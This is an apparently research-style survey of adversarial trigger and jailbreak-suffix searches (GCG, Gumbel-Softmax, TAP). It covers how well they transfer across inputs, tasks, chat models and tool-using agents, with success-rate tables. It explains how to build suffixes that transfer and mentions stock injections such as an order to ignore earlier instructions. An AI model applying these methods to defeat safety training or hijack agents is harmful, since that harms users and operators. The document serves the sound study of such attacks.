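The other way to use gradients is to let each position hold a blend of tokens during the search and turn the blend into a real token at the end. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, did this with a technique called Gumbel-Softmax. Every token $j$ in the vocabulary has an adjustable score $\theta_{ij}$ at position $i$, and the program converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

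$$w_{ij}=\frac{\exp((\theta_{ij}+n_{ij})/\tau)}{\sum_{v}\exp((\theta_{iv}+n_{iv})/\tau)}$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is random noise drawn from the Gumbel distribution, and $\tau$ is a temperature that controls how evenly the weights are spread. The model receives the weighted average of all the embeddings, $\sum_j w_{ij}e_j$, instead of a single token's embedding. Ordinary gradient descent can then adjust the scores, because a small change in a score causes a small change in the loss.

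Suppose there are only two tokens, with scores of 1 and 0, and no noise. At a temperature of 2, their weights are 0.62 and 0.38. At a temperature of 0.1, the first token's weight is above 0.9999, so the blend is almost exactly that token. With noise, lowering the temperature towards zero makes the weights select a single token at random, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to be selected.

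Guo and colleagues attacked one input at a time, with added loss terms to keep the altered text fluent and close in meaning to the original. The attack cut BERT's accuracy on a news classification task from 95.1% to 2.5%. Soor and colleagues used the same relaxation to search for universal suffixes.

At the end, the blend has to be replaced with a real token, and a blend with a low loss may have no real token near it that does equally well. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, call this the projection gap. In the earlier example, again without noise, if the position can hold any blend of the current token, A and B, the best blend is 62.5% current token and 37.5% A, which lowers the loss by about 0.56. Choosing the token with the largest weight returns the current token, so the loss doesn't improve. Drawing a token at random according to the weights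 gives A 37.5% of the time, and swapping in A raises the loss by 1. Neither method can choose B, the only swap that helps, because its weight in the best blend is zero.

Researchers have tried several ways to narrow the gap. A low loss on the blend doesn't guarantee that every text drawn from the finished distribution will fool the model, so Guo and colleagues keep drawing until one does. Cakar and colleagues lower the temperature during the search, for example from 2.0 to 0.1, so that the blends are close to real tokens by the end. According to Cakar and colleagues, an earlier method called PEZ replaces each blend with the nearest real token before computing the loss, then uses the resulting gradient to adjust the blend.

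The evidence on how well this works for chat models is mixed. In the exact-string experiment that compared GCG with AutoPrompt, neither PEZ nor the method of Guo and colleagues got either model to output any of the target strings. Cakar and colleagues report that their version had a higher success rate than GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat and took about 2.5 minutes instead of 81. But they generated only one suffix per configuration in their long runs, and counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. On Google's Gemma 3 models, the success rate they measured fell from 100% on the smallest, whose output had become incoherent, to zero on the one with 12 billion parameters. Exact strings are a much harder target than the absence of a refusal phrase, so the two comparisons don't show which kind of search is better in general.

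### What the search optimises

All these searches score a candidate by its loss on particular examples and particular models. If $X$ is the set of examples, $M$ the set of source models and $L_m(t,x)$ the loss of model $m$ on example $x$ with trigger $t$, a universal trigger search looks for

$$\min_t\sum_{m\in M}\sum_{x\in X}L_m(t,x)$$

Often $M$ contains a single model. The sum then leaves out other models, tasks and prompt templates, so any transfer to them is a side effect. If one swap lowers the source model's loss slightly more than another, the search will choose that swap even if it makes the trigger useless everywhere else. The sum can also miss part of what the attacker wants from the source model itself. In Li and colleagues' tests of GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat, 54% of the suffixes produced the exact target opening, but only 38% counted as successful jailbreaks.

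With more examples, the search looks for a trigger that works on many inputs. The version of GCG for several requests adds up their gradients to build the shortlist and their losses to choose a swap. It scales down any large gradient first so that one request cannot dominate the shortlist. It starts with one request and adds the next only when the current suffix works on all the earlier ones, which gave better results than starting with all of them.

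Summing the loss across requests can still hide failures on some of them. Suppose one swap changes the loss on two requests by −3 and +1, and another changes each by −0.8. The totals are −2 and −1.6, so the search picks the first swap, although it makes one request harder to jailbreak. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that averaging the loss can overemphasise requests that are already easy to jailbreak. They also criticise GCG for following a single line of search too far. Their method takes into account how many requests a suffix works on, and explores several short searches before continuing the most promising ones. They report higher success rates in less time.

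Models can be added in the same way if they use the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. GCG makes its shortlist from one slope for each token in the vocabulary, so it can add the slopes from two models only when their tokens match. Different versions of Vicuna share a tokenizer and can be attacked together without changing the algorithm. Nurlanov and colleagues avoid this restriction because their search needs no gradients. They make a random swap, convert the result to ordinary text, and split the text with each model's own tokenizer before computing the loss.

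A trigger found on several models has to depend less on any one model's peculiarities, so it should work better on other models. Wallace and colleagues tested this on reading comprehension by searching on two copies of the BiDAF model, trained from different random starting points. For "who", "when" and "where" questions, the new triggers worked less well on BiDAF than triggers found on one copy. On three other models, they worked better in seven of the nine combinations of model and question type and worse in the other two. For "why" questions, the search found the same trigger as the search on one copy.

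A longer search can make transfer worse, even with several source models. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* describes a GCG run on four models in which the loss fell steeply in the first half and then levelled off. The attack's success on models outside the search rose during the first half, then began to fall.

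## Whether triggers carry over to other inputs and tasks

The first universal triggers carried over well to new inputs. Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers on one part of each classification dataset and measured the drop in accuracy on a separate part. It is harder to test whether such a trigger would work on a new task, because each of their classifiers could perform only one.

### What the first triggers exploited

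The three-word trigger against positive film reviews had a counterpart for negative ones, which lowered the classifier's accuracy on those reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers were more effective. On positive reviews, a one-word trigger lowered accuracy to 46%, and a ten-word trigger lowered it to 13%.

For natural language inference, a single word in front of the hypothesis worked as a trigger. Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers by averaging the gradients of two models, and kept a third model for testing. For each label, the table shows accuracy without a trigger, then the average accuracy over the five best trigger words, each used alone.

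| True label | Source model 1 | Source model 2 | Held-out model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 89.5 → 0.8 | 89.5 → 0.5 | 90.9 → 0.6 |
| Neutral | 84.6 → 3.8 | 79.7 → 16.1 | 83.0 → 19.0 |
| Contradiction | 86.3 → 78.3 | 84.8 → 66.6 | 85.2 → 65.8 |

One negative pronoun made the second model label 99.4% of the entailment pairs as contradictions. To see why, Wallace and colleagues turned to SNLI, the dataset behind all three models. They measured how strongly each word in its hypotheses goes with each label, using pointwise mutual information:

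$$\text{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

The PMI is zero if the word $w$ and the label $c$ are independent. Suppose, for example, that 1% of hypotheses contain a certain word, a third of all pairs are contradictions, and 0.9% of pairs are contradictions whose hypothesis contains the word. The PMI is then $\log 2.7$, or about 1. A model that answered "contradiction" whenever the word appeared would be right 90% of the time without using the premise.

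All ten of the listed trigger words for contradiction were in the top 3% of words by this measure, and the pronoun ranked first. Wallace and colleagues also found triggers without a search. They chose three words with a high PMI for contradiction, and each one, used as a trigger, cut the second model's accuracy on entailment pairs to below 4%.

No word made the models much more likely to label a pair as entailment. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models tend to predict entailment when the premise and hypothesis share words, and a fixed trigger can't share words with every premise.

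The results for reading comprehension were less clear-cut. A trigger succeeded if the model gave exactly the answer planted in it. On the source model, the triggers succeeded for 32% of "why" questions and for 44% to 48% of "who", "when" and "where" questions. The planted answer on its own succeeded for only 0.6% of "why" questions and 14% to 29% of the others, so the surrounding words accounted for much of the triggers' success.

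Word statistics explain only part of that. Wallace and colleagues built 20 triggers for each question type from words that often appear next to correct answers, and the best of these did only slightly better than the planted answer alone. When they cut each question down to its question word, the model returned the planted date every time for "when?" and the planted reason 96% of the time for "why?". It seems to have been choosing whatever looked like the right type of answer. After they replaced the planted answers with others of the same type and left the rest of each trigger unchanged, the triggers succeeded 41% to 49% of the time.

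Both weaknesses come from a particular kind of training. A film-review classifier isn't trained to pick a date out of a paragraph, and its training doesn't particularly encourage it to link a negative pronoun with contradiction.

### Why a single-task classifier can't settle the question

A search needs a loss, and a single-task classifier's loss is computed from that task's labels, so the search produces a trigger built for that task. To try the trigger on another task, a researcher needs a classifier with different weights and training data. If the trigger fails there, the cause could be the new task, model or data.

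The 2019 results show that triggers exploited regularities in one dataset, but not what would happen if the same model could perform other tasks.

To test whether triggers carry over to other tasks, researchers can either adapt one pre-trained model to several tasks or use a model that takes its task from the prompt, such as a chat model. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meade and colleagues' triggers kept about three-quarters of their average success rate on new instructions. However, the attacker's aim was to get a compliant answer to every instruction.

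### Triggers found before there is a task

In *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) searched for triggers without choosing a task. They ran the search on RoBERTa-large, which had learned only to fill in missing words. They hid a word in each of 512 passages of plain text and inserted a candidate trigger nearby. They used a version of Wallace and colleagues' gradient search to find triggers that made the model as unlikely as possible to predict the hidden word.

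Next, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on six classification tasks, training it further on only a few labelled examples, usually 16 per label. They kept the fill-in-the-blank format from Shin and colleagues' AutoPrompt. The table shows the share of correct predictions that at least one of three five-token triggers overturned, and the same share for three sets of five random words.

| Task | Searched triggers (%) | Random words (%) |
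|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 36.0 | 17.7 |
| Fake news | 61.8 | 12.8 |
| Hate speech | 51.1 | 29.2 |
| Sentiment (IMDB) | 43.7 | 8.1 |
| Sentiment (SST) | 62.6 | 33.0 |
| News topics | 43.9 | 5.6 |
| Mean | 49.9 | 17.7 |

The triggers found by search beat random words on every task, by 32 points on average. The attack had three tries at each example, so a single trigger would do less well than this. Results also varied widely with the wording of the prompt. For news topics, the mean was 44%, with a spread of 38 points around it. Training on more examples weakened the triggers, and hand-written prompts were more robust than prompts with only a blank next to the text.

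Many of the triggers looked like text left over from web pages, such as button labels and scraps of code. Xu and colleagues think that RoBERTa learned misleading associations from badly cleaned pages in its pre-training data. If so, these triggers exploit a regularity in a dataset, as the SNLI words did, but all six classifiers inherited this one from RoBERTa.

Whether triggers found in the pre-trained model still worked after fine-tuning depended on how the model was adapted. In conventional fine-tuning, a new output layer replaces the fill-in-the-blank format and reads a single embedding that stands for the whole text. Xu and colleagues searched for triggers that would shift this embedding as far as possible in the pre-trained model. After fine-tuning, those triggers overturned only 9.3% of correct predictions on average, compared with 7.0% for random words. Xu and colleagues attribute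 this weak effect to fine-tuning itself having moved the embedding a long way. However, this search had a different objective from the one used for the fill-in-the-blank format, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fine-tuning method.

The original triggers also flipped 41% of correct predictions by classifiers built on a different model, BERT-large. There is no random-word figure for BERT, so it is unclear how much of that is due to the search.

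*Snare* (2026) reports a much sharper loss. The success rate of suffixes found on three families of language models fell to zero in every family after the models were trained further with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. This further training appears to be the paper's own defence against suffix searches, though, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary fine-tuning.

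### One model that answers many questions

*FlipJev* keeps the model fixed while the task changes. It attacks Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns decisions instead of text. A developer sends Jev a question, such as "Is this news text about sports?", and a document in a separate field. Jev returns a probability for each permitted answer. A new question creates a new task without changing the model's weights. The attacker can add text to the document but can't change the question.

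Ready-made prompt injections had no effect. In the main tests, Jev had to say whether an email mentioned a machine learning course. The injections included a plain demand for the wrong answer, an order to ignore earlier instructions and a forged copy of Jev's output. An injection counted as successful only if Jev answered incorrectly on the altered email but correctly on both the clean version and a harmless control. This never happened in 10,240 paired tests. The number of independent attempts was smaller, because many tests reused the same 40 emails and each email counted once for each of four versions of the question. But five injections also failed on every document they were tried on from eleven other datasets.

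*FlipJev* then searched for suffixes with an evolutionary algorithm, which needs only the probabilities that Jev returns. Each round took the best suffixes so far, at most 16, and made 64 new versions by inserting, deleting, replacing or rearranging words. Each version was scored by the average probability of "no" across ten documents. The search tried up to 5,000 candidates. A suffix could have no more than 32 tokens. It also couldn't contain words about the subject of the question, so that the correct answer would stay the same.

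The search produced one suffix for each of nine datasets. The program then tried each suffix on new documents for which Jev had correctly and confidently answered "yes".

| Documents | Subject of the question | Average length (tokens) | New documents flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent abstracts | Chemistry or metallurgy | 109 | 67% |
| DBpedia entries | Companies | 66 | 63% |
| TREC questions | People | 15 | 57% |
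| European court cases | Torture or degrading treatment | 2,163 | 57% |
| Full research papers | Computer science | 2,831 | 50% |
| 20 Newsgroups posts | Space | 283 | 42% |
| Yahoo! Answers posts | Sports | 86 | 33% |
| AG News stories | Sports | 50 | 10% |
| Research abstracts | Computer science | 261 | 10% |

In total, the suffixes flipped 114 of 264 documents, or 43%. Jev's probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the program submitted each document ten times and counted a flip only if most of the answers changed. None of the documents flipped with no suffix, with a neutral note at the end, or with the text from which each search had started.

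Using one suffix for a whole dataset did better than searching for a separate suffix for each document, which flipped 58 of 180. The comparison favours the shared suffix, because its search could use up to about 50,000 queries (5,000 candidates on ten documents each), while each separate search was limited to 2,000.

### How far Jev's suffixes carried over

*FlipJev* tested each suffix on new tasks by adding it to 20 documents from each of the other eight datasets, without further search. The flip rate averaged 18% over the 72 pairings, less than half the rate on the suffixes' own datasets, and only 21 pairings reached 20%.

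Much of that average comes from one suffix, which was found on full research papers. It flipped 90% to 100% of documents in five other datasets and 45% of the court cases. Without its eight pairings, the remaining suffixes average at most about 13%.

Oddly, this suffix flipped only half of the new documents from its own dataset. Length may be part of the reason, since the search had to find a suffix that worked at the end of a long paper, and the documents in the five other datasets are far shorter. But the suffix also flipped fewer than 90% of the TREC questions and Yahoo! posts, which are short too.

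The new tasks were also quite similar to the old ones. In every task, the model had to answer whether a text was about some subject, and the attack was meant to change a "yes" to a "no". AG News and Yahoo! Answers both included a question about sports, and both sets of research texts included one about computer science. The results therefore show transfer to new subjects, but they are much weaker evidence of transfer to a different kind of task.

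Changing the form of the answer could stop a suffix from working at all. The search had optimised each suffix for a question that Jev answers as true or false, but every request also included the same question as a choice between named options. On five of the nine datasets, the suffixes flipped none of the 150 multiple-choice answers, although the document and the subject were the same. On the other four, they flipped 13% to 46%. Searches aimed at the multiple-choice form found different suffixes. Those for DBpedia and patents flipped 22 of 60 multiple-choice answers, but only 2 of 60 true-or-false answers.

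*FlipJev* also tested suffixes on different data while keeping the questions the same. It used two further datasets containing records of what AI agents did, and Jev rated the harm in each record from 0 to 4. A suffix found on one dataset, ATBench, lowered the ratings in the other, R-Judge, by 0.38 on average, about the same as the 0.37 reduction from the suffix found on R-Judge. But the reductions were usually too small to change the verdict. The R-Judge suffix changed only one of 30 unsafe verdicts to safe.

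### Why most of the suffixes contain "no" or "false"

Eight of the nine suffixes contain a word for the negative answer. This is expected, since the search rewarded a high probability of "no", and "false" was the name of the negative option. The setup also made these words more likely to appear, because the starting text contained "no" and the program drew replacement words from a list of about 110 general terms, including "question", "answer", "true" and "false".

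A negative word was not enough by itself. When *FlipJev* retested the suffixes, they flipped 46% of the documents. Replacing the negative word with its opposite cut this to 3%, and deleting the word "question" cut it to 4%. Removing the negative word, keeping only that word, or shuffling the words cut it to zero.

Most of the suffixes add a second question to the end of the document, roughly "Is the negative answer accurate?" *FlipJev* argues that this text sways Jev through its surface form, and that Jev isn't obeying it as an instruction. In a test that supports this, the developer's question included a warning to ignore any instructions in the document, yet the share of flipped documents rose from 46% to 59%. The rise came from five datasets whose suffixes share a pattern. The warning contains words such as "question" and "label", which apparently helped to complete that pattern.

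This also suggests why some suffixes carried over. All nine questions have the same negative answer, so a suffix that acts through the name of that answer can work for any subject. The word list made such suffixes more likely because it contained general terms and almost nothing specific to chemistry or sport. A search over the whole vocabulary might have found suffixes that transferred less well.

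All of these results come from one version of Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, and similar models may not share the weakness. TypeSafe doesn't publish Jev's weights, so outsiders can't run a gradient search on it for comparison.

### Where the tie to one task comes from

Gradient search doesn't seem to be the main reason triggers fail to carry over to other inputs and tasks. Xu and colleagues used it and found triggers that worked on six tasks. *FlipJev* used no gradients, and its suffixes still lost more than half of their effect when the question changed.

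*Universal Adversarial Triggers* compares the methods more directly in a small replication of the sentiment experiment. It ran Wallace and colleagues' gradient search and a random search, which drew words at random and kept those with the best loss. The gradient search cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to 9%, and the random search cut it to 11%. Both returned openly negative words, which Wallace and colleagues had barred. Such words arguably change what a review says, so some of the predictions counted as errors may be correct. Still, both methods found words about sentiment, which suggests that the loss and the permitted vocabulary tied the triggers to the task.

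The case for training data is stronger, at least for natural language inference, where Wallace and colleagues could identify effective triggers from word counts. Xu and colleagues' triggers contained fragments of web pages, which also supports this explanation. A trigger that exploits a quirk of one task's dataset should work only on that task, while one that exploits a quirk of the pre-training data can work on every classifier that inherits the quirk. The evidence is weaker for reading comprehension, where word counts explained little, and for Jev, whose training data is not public.

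Early work used single-task models, so it couldn't measure transfer between tasks without also changing the model. But changing the model can't fully explain why triggers often fail to transfer. Jev's weights were the same for every question, and the flip rate was still below 20% in 51 of the 72 pairings.

Whether a trigger carries over probably depends more on what the search rewards than on how it chooses words. A loss on one dataset's labels does not favor triggers that work elsewhere, whereas a loss on missing words, or on an answer that many questions share, at least makes such a trigger possible. Soor and colleagues used a gradient method to find suffixes that lowered accuracy on several tasks, which is also hard to reconcile with the idea that gradients cause poor transfer. None of these studies compared searches with and without gradients on one multi-task model, using the same loss,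 vocabulary and budget, which would be necessary to measure the effect of gradients alone.

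## Whether triggers carry over to other models

An attacker who wants to jailbreak a commercial chatbot usually can't run a gradient search on it, because the company keeps the weights private. The attacker can instead search on an open model and hope the trigger also works on the chatbot. Experiments in 2023 suggested that this often succeeds. Later experiments found much less transfer, partly because they used different target models and counted successes differently.

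### The 2023 results

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* reports three GCG searches on the same 25 harmful requests. Two searches used Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B as source models, and the third added two sizes of Guanaco, another open model. The researchers kept the suffix with the lowest loss from each search and tested these suffixes on commercial models with 388 new requests. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

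| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request and "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined into one | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
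| Any of the four suffixes works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The paper's best-known figures come from the ensemble in the last row, which counts a request as a success if any of the three short suffixes or the long one worked. In the paper's text, the success rates are 87.9% for GPT-3.5, 53.6% for GPT-4, 66% for PaLM-2 and 2.1% for Claude 2. The table has lower figures for the two GPT models, and the introduction gives "up to 84%" for both.

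Single suffixes also transferred substantially. GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of the plain requests and 47.4% of them when the Vicuna and Guanaco suffix was added. Asking the model in ordinary words to start with "Sure, here's" was much less effective. Claude 2 was the exception, with the best single suffix working on only about seven of the 388 requests.

The suffixes also succeeded almost every time on several open models not used in the search, though less often on others, such as ChatGLM-6B. It is unclear what the exact rates for open models measure, because the paper describes the same bars in its chart as an average over the suffixes in one place and as the maximum in another.

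The paper cautions that the GPT-3.5 result may partly reflect that model's relationship to Vicuna. Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which makes it partly a copy of GPT-3.5, and research on image classifiers has found that attacks transfer better between a model and its copy than between unrelated models. Claude 2's low rate may not be due only to its training, since Claude's chat interface appeared to filter some requests before the model processed them. The researchers told the companies about the attack before publishing and expected the published examples to stop working.

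### What extra attempts add

An ensemble helps most when its suffixes fail on different requests. For example, if four suffixes each work on 30% of requests, the ensemble's attack success rate is 30% if they all work on the same requests and $1-0.7^4$, or about 76%, if their successes are independent.

In the 2023 results, the ensemble's success rate was higher than the best single suffix's by 30 percentage points on PaLM-2, 12 on GPT-4 and 7 on GPT-3.5. PaLM-2's responses varied at random, so the researchers generated eight for each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. The ensemble therefore had up to 32 chances per request on that model. The best single suffix scored 36.1% by this measure, but its success rate per response could have been as low as 5% if all requests were equally vulnerable, or as high as 36% if the same requests succeeded every time.

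An attacker who can try four suffixes and see the results gets the ensemble's success rate. But that rate overstates how well any one suffix transfers, and three searches are too few to tell how often a search finds a suffix that transfers. For example, the best suffix from Vicuna alone scored 2.6% on Claude 1, while the suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco scored 37.6%. The extra source models may have caused the improvement, but only one search used them, so it could also be due to chance.

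### Thirteen open models

In 2024, Meade and colleagues ran GCG three times on each of three sets of source models: Vicuna-7B alone, both Vicuna models, and both Vicuna models with both Guanaco models. They tried the triggers on 13 open models and used a judge model to measure the change in attack success rate (ΔASR). They tested the triggers on the same 25 instructions they had used in the search, so unfamiliar instructions can't explain a failure to transfer.

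Six of the 13 models, two each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, had gone through preference optimisation, which trains a model on judgements about which of two responses is better. The mean ΔASR was zero on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β. None of these three gave a harmful response to AdvBench instructions without a trigger, so the zero mean indicates that the triggers never worked on them.

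Triggers transferred better to some of the other models. Triggers from two of the three source sets had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat, and those found using Vicuna alone had some effect on Guanaco-7B. OpenChat-3.5-7B resisted the triggers even though it had not gone through preference optimisation for safety.

Meade and colleagues then searched for triggers on the six preference-trained models, individually and in three pairs from the same family. None of these nine searches produced triggers that worked consistently on other models. Even triggers found on Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on Llama-2-13B-Chat, and vice versa.

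This last result is weaker evidence against transfer than it appears, because some of the triggers didn't work on their own source model either. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, the average ΔASR was only 4%, and two of the three triggers had no effect on any of the 25 instructions, so they couldn't show whether working triggers transfer. *AnchorRep* (2026) found a similar difficulty with a newer model. GCG succeeded on 77% of requests when run directly on Mistral, but on only 5% when run directly on Llama-3-8B. A low transfer rate from a model like Llama-3-8B could mean that triggers don't carry over, or just that the search rarely found one that worked.

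Searches on Vicuna are more informative about transfer because GCG usually finds triggers that work on it. Those triggers fail on Llama 2, Gemma and Starling, which suggests that differences between the models prevent transfer.

### Why the 2023 and 2024 results differ

Meade and colleagues list three differences between their experiment and the 2023 one. They used a more varied subset of AdvBench, because 25 of the original instructions contain the word "bomb". They also used a judge model, whereas the 2023 experiment relied mainly on searching responses for stock refusal phrases. Finally, they tested transfer to open models trained with preference optimisation, although the 2023 targets included one such model, Llama-2-7B-Chat.

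Meade and colleagues don't think their results contradict the 2023 data. When they scored responses by checking for refusal phrases, they reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5-Turbo but found little to GPT-4. They drew few conclusions from either model because OpenAI might have blocked known triggers or added filters. So the disagreement is mainly about whether success on GPT-3.5 and some open models justified calling triggers universally transferable.

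In their experiments, the type of safety training made a large difference to how easily a model could be attacked. They trained a base Llama 2 model on responses written by Llama-2-7B-Chat, which taught it to refuse almost as often as the chat model. Without a trigger, it gave harmful responses to an average of 0.2% of instructions across five collections. But GCG reached a high ΔASR on this copy within a few steps, while the original was much slower and harder to attack. Triggers found on other models also transferred more often to models trained on example responses, such as Koala-7B and Saferpaca-7B, than to preference-trained models.

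A trigger that worked on one of these fine-tuned models usually worked on new instructions too. For all four models that Meade and colleagues examined most closely, the mean ΔASR was higher on 25 new AdvBench instructions than on the 25 used in the search. The triggers were almost as effective on instructions about controversial topics and hate speech, although the search had used none from those collections. They were less effective on Q-Harm, another collection. One of the three Q-Harm instructions printed in the paper is a harmless geography question, so part of the shortfall may come from questions with no harmful answer.

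These triggers thus worked across instructions but were often specific to one model. Meade and colleagues caution that the instructions were all of similar length, and that triggers might work less well on longer ones.

### Injections against AI agents

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested how well prompt injections transfer between AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email. The researchers used a simulation called AgentDojo and paired users' tasks with attackers' tasks in 80 combinations, covering office work, banking, travel and Slack messaging. After each try, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's task, such as sending an email, so the success rates don't depend on a judge model.

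For the gradient attack, the researchers wrote the attacker's task in plain words and used GCG to choose 15 tokens to put before it and 15 to put after it. They looked for tokens that would make the agent announce that it would do the task. In the single-task version, they ran a separate search for each pair of tasks. In the universal version, they used 18 training pairs to find one set of tokens that could surround any attacker's task. They ran each search four times and tried each resulting injection six times.

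On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, GCG succeeded in 23.0% of tries in the single-task version and 24.1% in the universal version. The plain instruction succeeded about 25% of the time on Slack, 20% in banking and almost never in the other two domains, or about 11% on average across all four. The searched tokens roughly doubled the success rate.

Hofer and colleagues then tested the injections from Qwen3-4B on seven other models without any further search. They used 20 pairs of tasks and only injections that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B, which left out triggers that had no success to transfer.

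| Model | Single-task ASR (%) | Universal ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 | under 2 | under 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | under 2 | under 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2 | under 2 |

The universal injections were weaker than the single-task injections on the source model but transferred better. On Qwen3-32B, they kept 76% of their original success rate, while the single-task injections kept 40%. This fits the idea that a search over more examples overfits less, even though all the examples came from one source model.

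Hofer and colleagues conclude that the main barrier to transfer is between model families, since the success rate fell only gradually as the Qwen models got larger. But every model they tested outside the Qwen family was commercial, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a different family from that of a commercial developer's safety training. Testing an open model of similar size from another family would help. Some of the success on the larger Qwen models may also come from the readable instruction in the middle of the injection, because these success rates don't subtract the rate for that instruction alone.

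GPT-5 was also hard to attack directly. The strongest attack that used GPT-5 itself during the search succeeded in only 4.7% of tries, so a transferred attack was unlikely to succeed often. GPT-5 often asked for more details instead of acting, which defeated injections that relied on the agent working alone. The four commercial models might therefore have resisted most injections regardless of which model was used in the search. Hofer and colleagues also note that they used only one source model and that searching on several at once might improve transfer.

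### Random tokens and readable injections

In the same experiments, Hofer and colleagues replaced GCG's gradient-based shortlist with random tokens. They kept the rest of the search unchanged, so both versions chose the best candidate by its loss on Qwen3-4B. On that model, in the Slack and office domains, the random version succeeded in about 33% of tries and the gradient version in about 25%. At least one of four attempts succeeded for about 67% of task pairs with the random version and 50% with the gradient version. This shows that the gradient was of little use to the search, but not whether it makes transfer worse, because Hofer and colleagues didn't report how well the random version's injections transferred.

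Injections written by a language model did better than either version of GCG across the full set of tasks. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), one model writes several injections and another scores the agent's responses. A program keeps the most promising injections and returns them to the first model to improve. TAP needs no gradients and produces readable text, such as a fake notice from an administrator. On Qwen3-4B, universal TAP succeeded in 45.2% of tries, compared with 24.1% for universal GCG. It was also faster, taking about 2.4 hours per search instead of 21.9.

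TAP's lead depended heavily on which model wrote the injections. The 45.2% figure came from injections written by GPT-5. With GPT-5-mini, universal TAP succeeded in only 10.7% of tries, less than half of GCG's rate.

To test transfer to a new domain, Hofer and colleagues left travel out of the universal searches. On Qwen3-4B, TAP lost little of its effectiveness in travel, while GCG's success rate fell more steeply. Averaged over the target models, TAP succeeded in about 21% of travel attempts. On GPT-5, it never succeeded in travel but had some success on new combinations of tasks from the search domains.

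These results suggest that readable injections carry over better to new tasks. They don't show that readable injections carry over better to new models, because TAP searched separately on each target model, while GCG's injections for GPT-5 came from other models. Readable text can also fail to transfer. Hofer and colleagues cite a public competition that found 95 attacks that worked on a Qwen model but on none of the closed commercial models.

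### The best of 50 suffixes

Some GCG suffixes transfer widely between models, even when the search used only one request and one source model. In *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) made one suffix for each of 50 AdvBench requests on each source model. They then tried every suffix on all 50 requests and on five open models.

This design allowed them to measure success in three ways. Let $J(q_i,t_j)$ be 1 if suffix $t_j$, made for request $q_j$, gets a harmful response to request $q_i$, and 0 if it doesn't. With $N$ requests, the three rates are

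$$\text{ASR}_{\text{own}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i J(q_i,t_i)$$

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{average}}=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i\sum_j J(q_i,t_j)$$

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{best}}=\max_j\frac{1}{N}\sum_i J(q_i,t_j)$$

The first rate uses each suffix only on its own request. The average rate is what an attacker could expect from a suffix picked at random, and the best rate is for the single suffix that works on the most requests. Suppose there are three requests, each with its own suffix. The suffix for request 2 works on requests 1 and 3 but not on request 2, and the other two suffixes never work. The same suffixes then have an own-request rate of 0%, an average rate of 22% and a best rate of 67%.

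On the source model, the best suffix scored 88% on Llama-2, compared with an own-request rate of 34%, and 18% on Llama-3, compared with 2%. When Huang and colleagues moved suffixes to other models, the best transfer rate rose from 22% to 82% on Mistral-v0.2, from 54% to 92% on Mistral-v0.1, and from 50% to 94% on Vicuna.

Huang and colleagues chose the best suffix for each pair of source and target models using the same 50 requests on which they reported its score. This favours suffixes that happened to do well on those requests, but luck can't explain most of the gain. If all 50 suffixes had a true success rate of 22%, the highest score among them on 50 independent requests would typically be about 35%, well below 82%.

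Even the best suffixes had fairly low success rates when transferred to Llama-2 or Llama-3. This agrees with Meade and colleagues' finding that preference-trained models resist transferred triggers. The best-of-50 results therefore show that triggers can transfer widely, but not that they transfer to every model.

*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, a workshop version of the same work, also tested a commercial model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, where one of the 50 suffixes from Llama-2 worked on 50% of requests. The set also contained suffixes that reached 86% on Mistral and 56% on Vicuna, but the best suffix for one model may not be the best for another.

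### How often a search finds such a suffix

The best-of-50 results show that a transferable trigger exists, but not that a typical search will find one. Huang and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10% of their suffixes were both universal and transferable. If the share were 5%, three independent searches would have a 14% chance of finding at least one such suffix, while 50 would have a 92% chance.

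Meade and colleagues make a claim about typical searches, and they explicitly don't rule out triggers that transfer to preference-trained models. They use "unreliable" to mean that most GCG runs fail to find a good trigger, and "inconsistent" to mean that a trigger found on one set of source models fails on most other models. Both claims allow for a rare suffix that transfers well.

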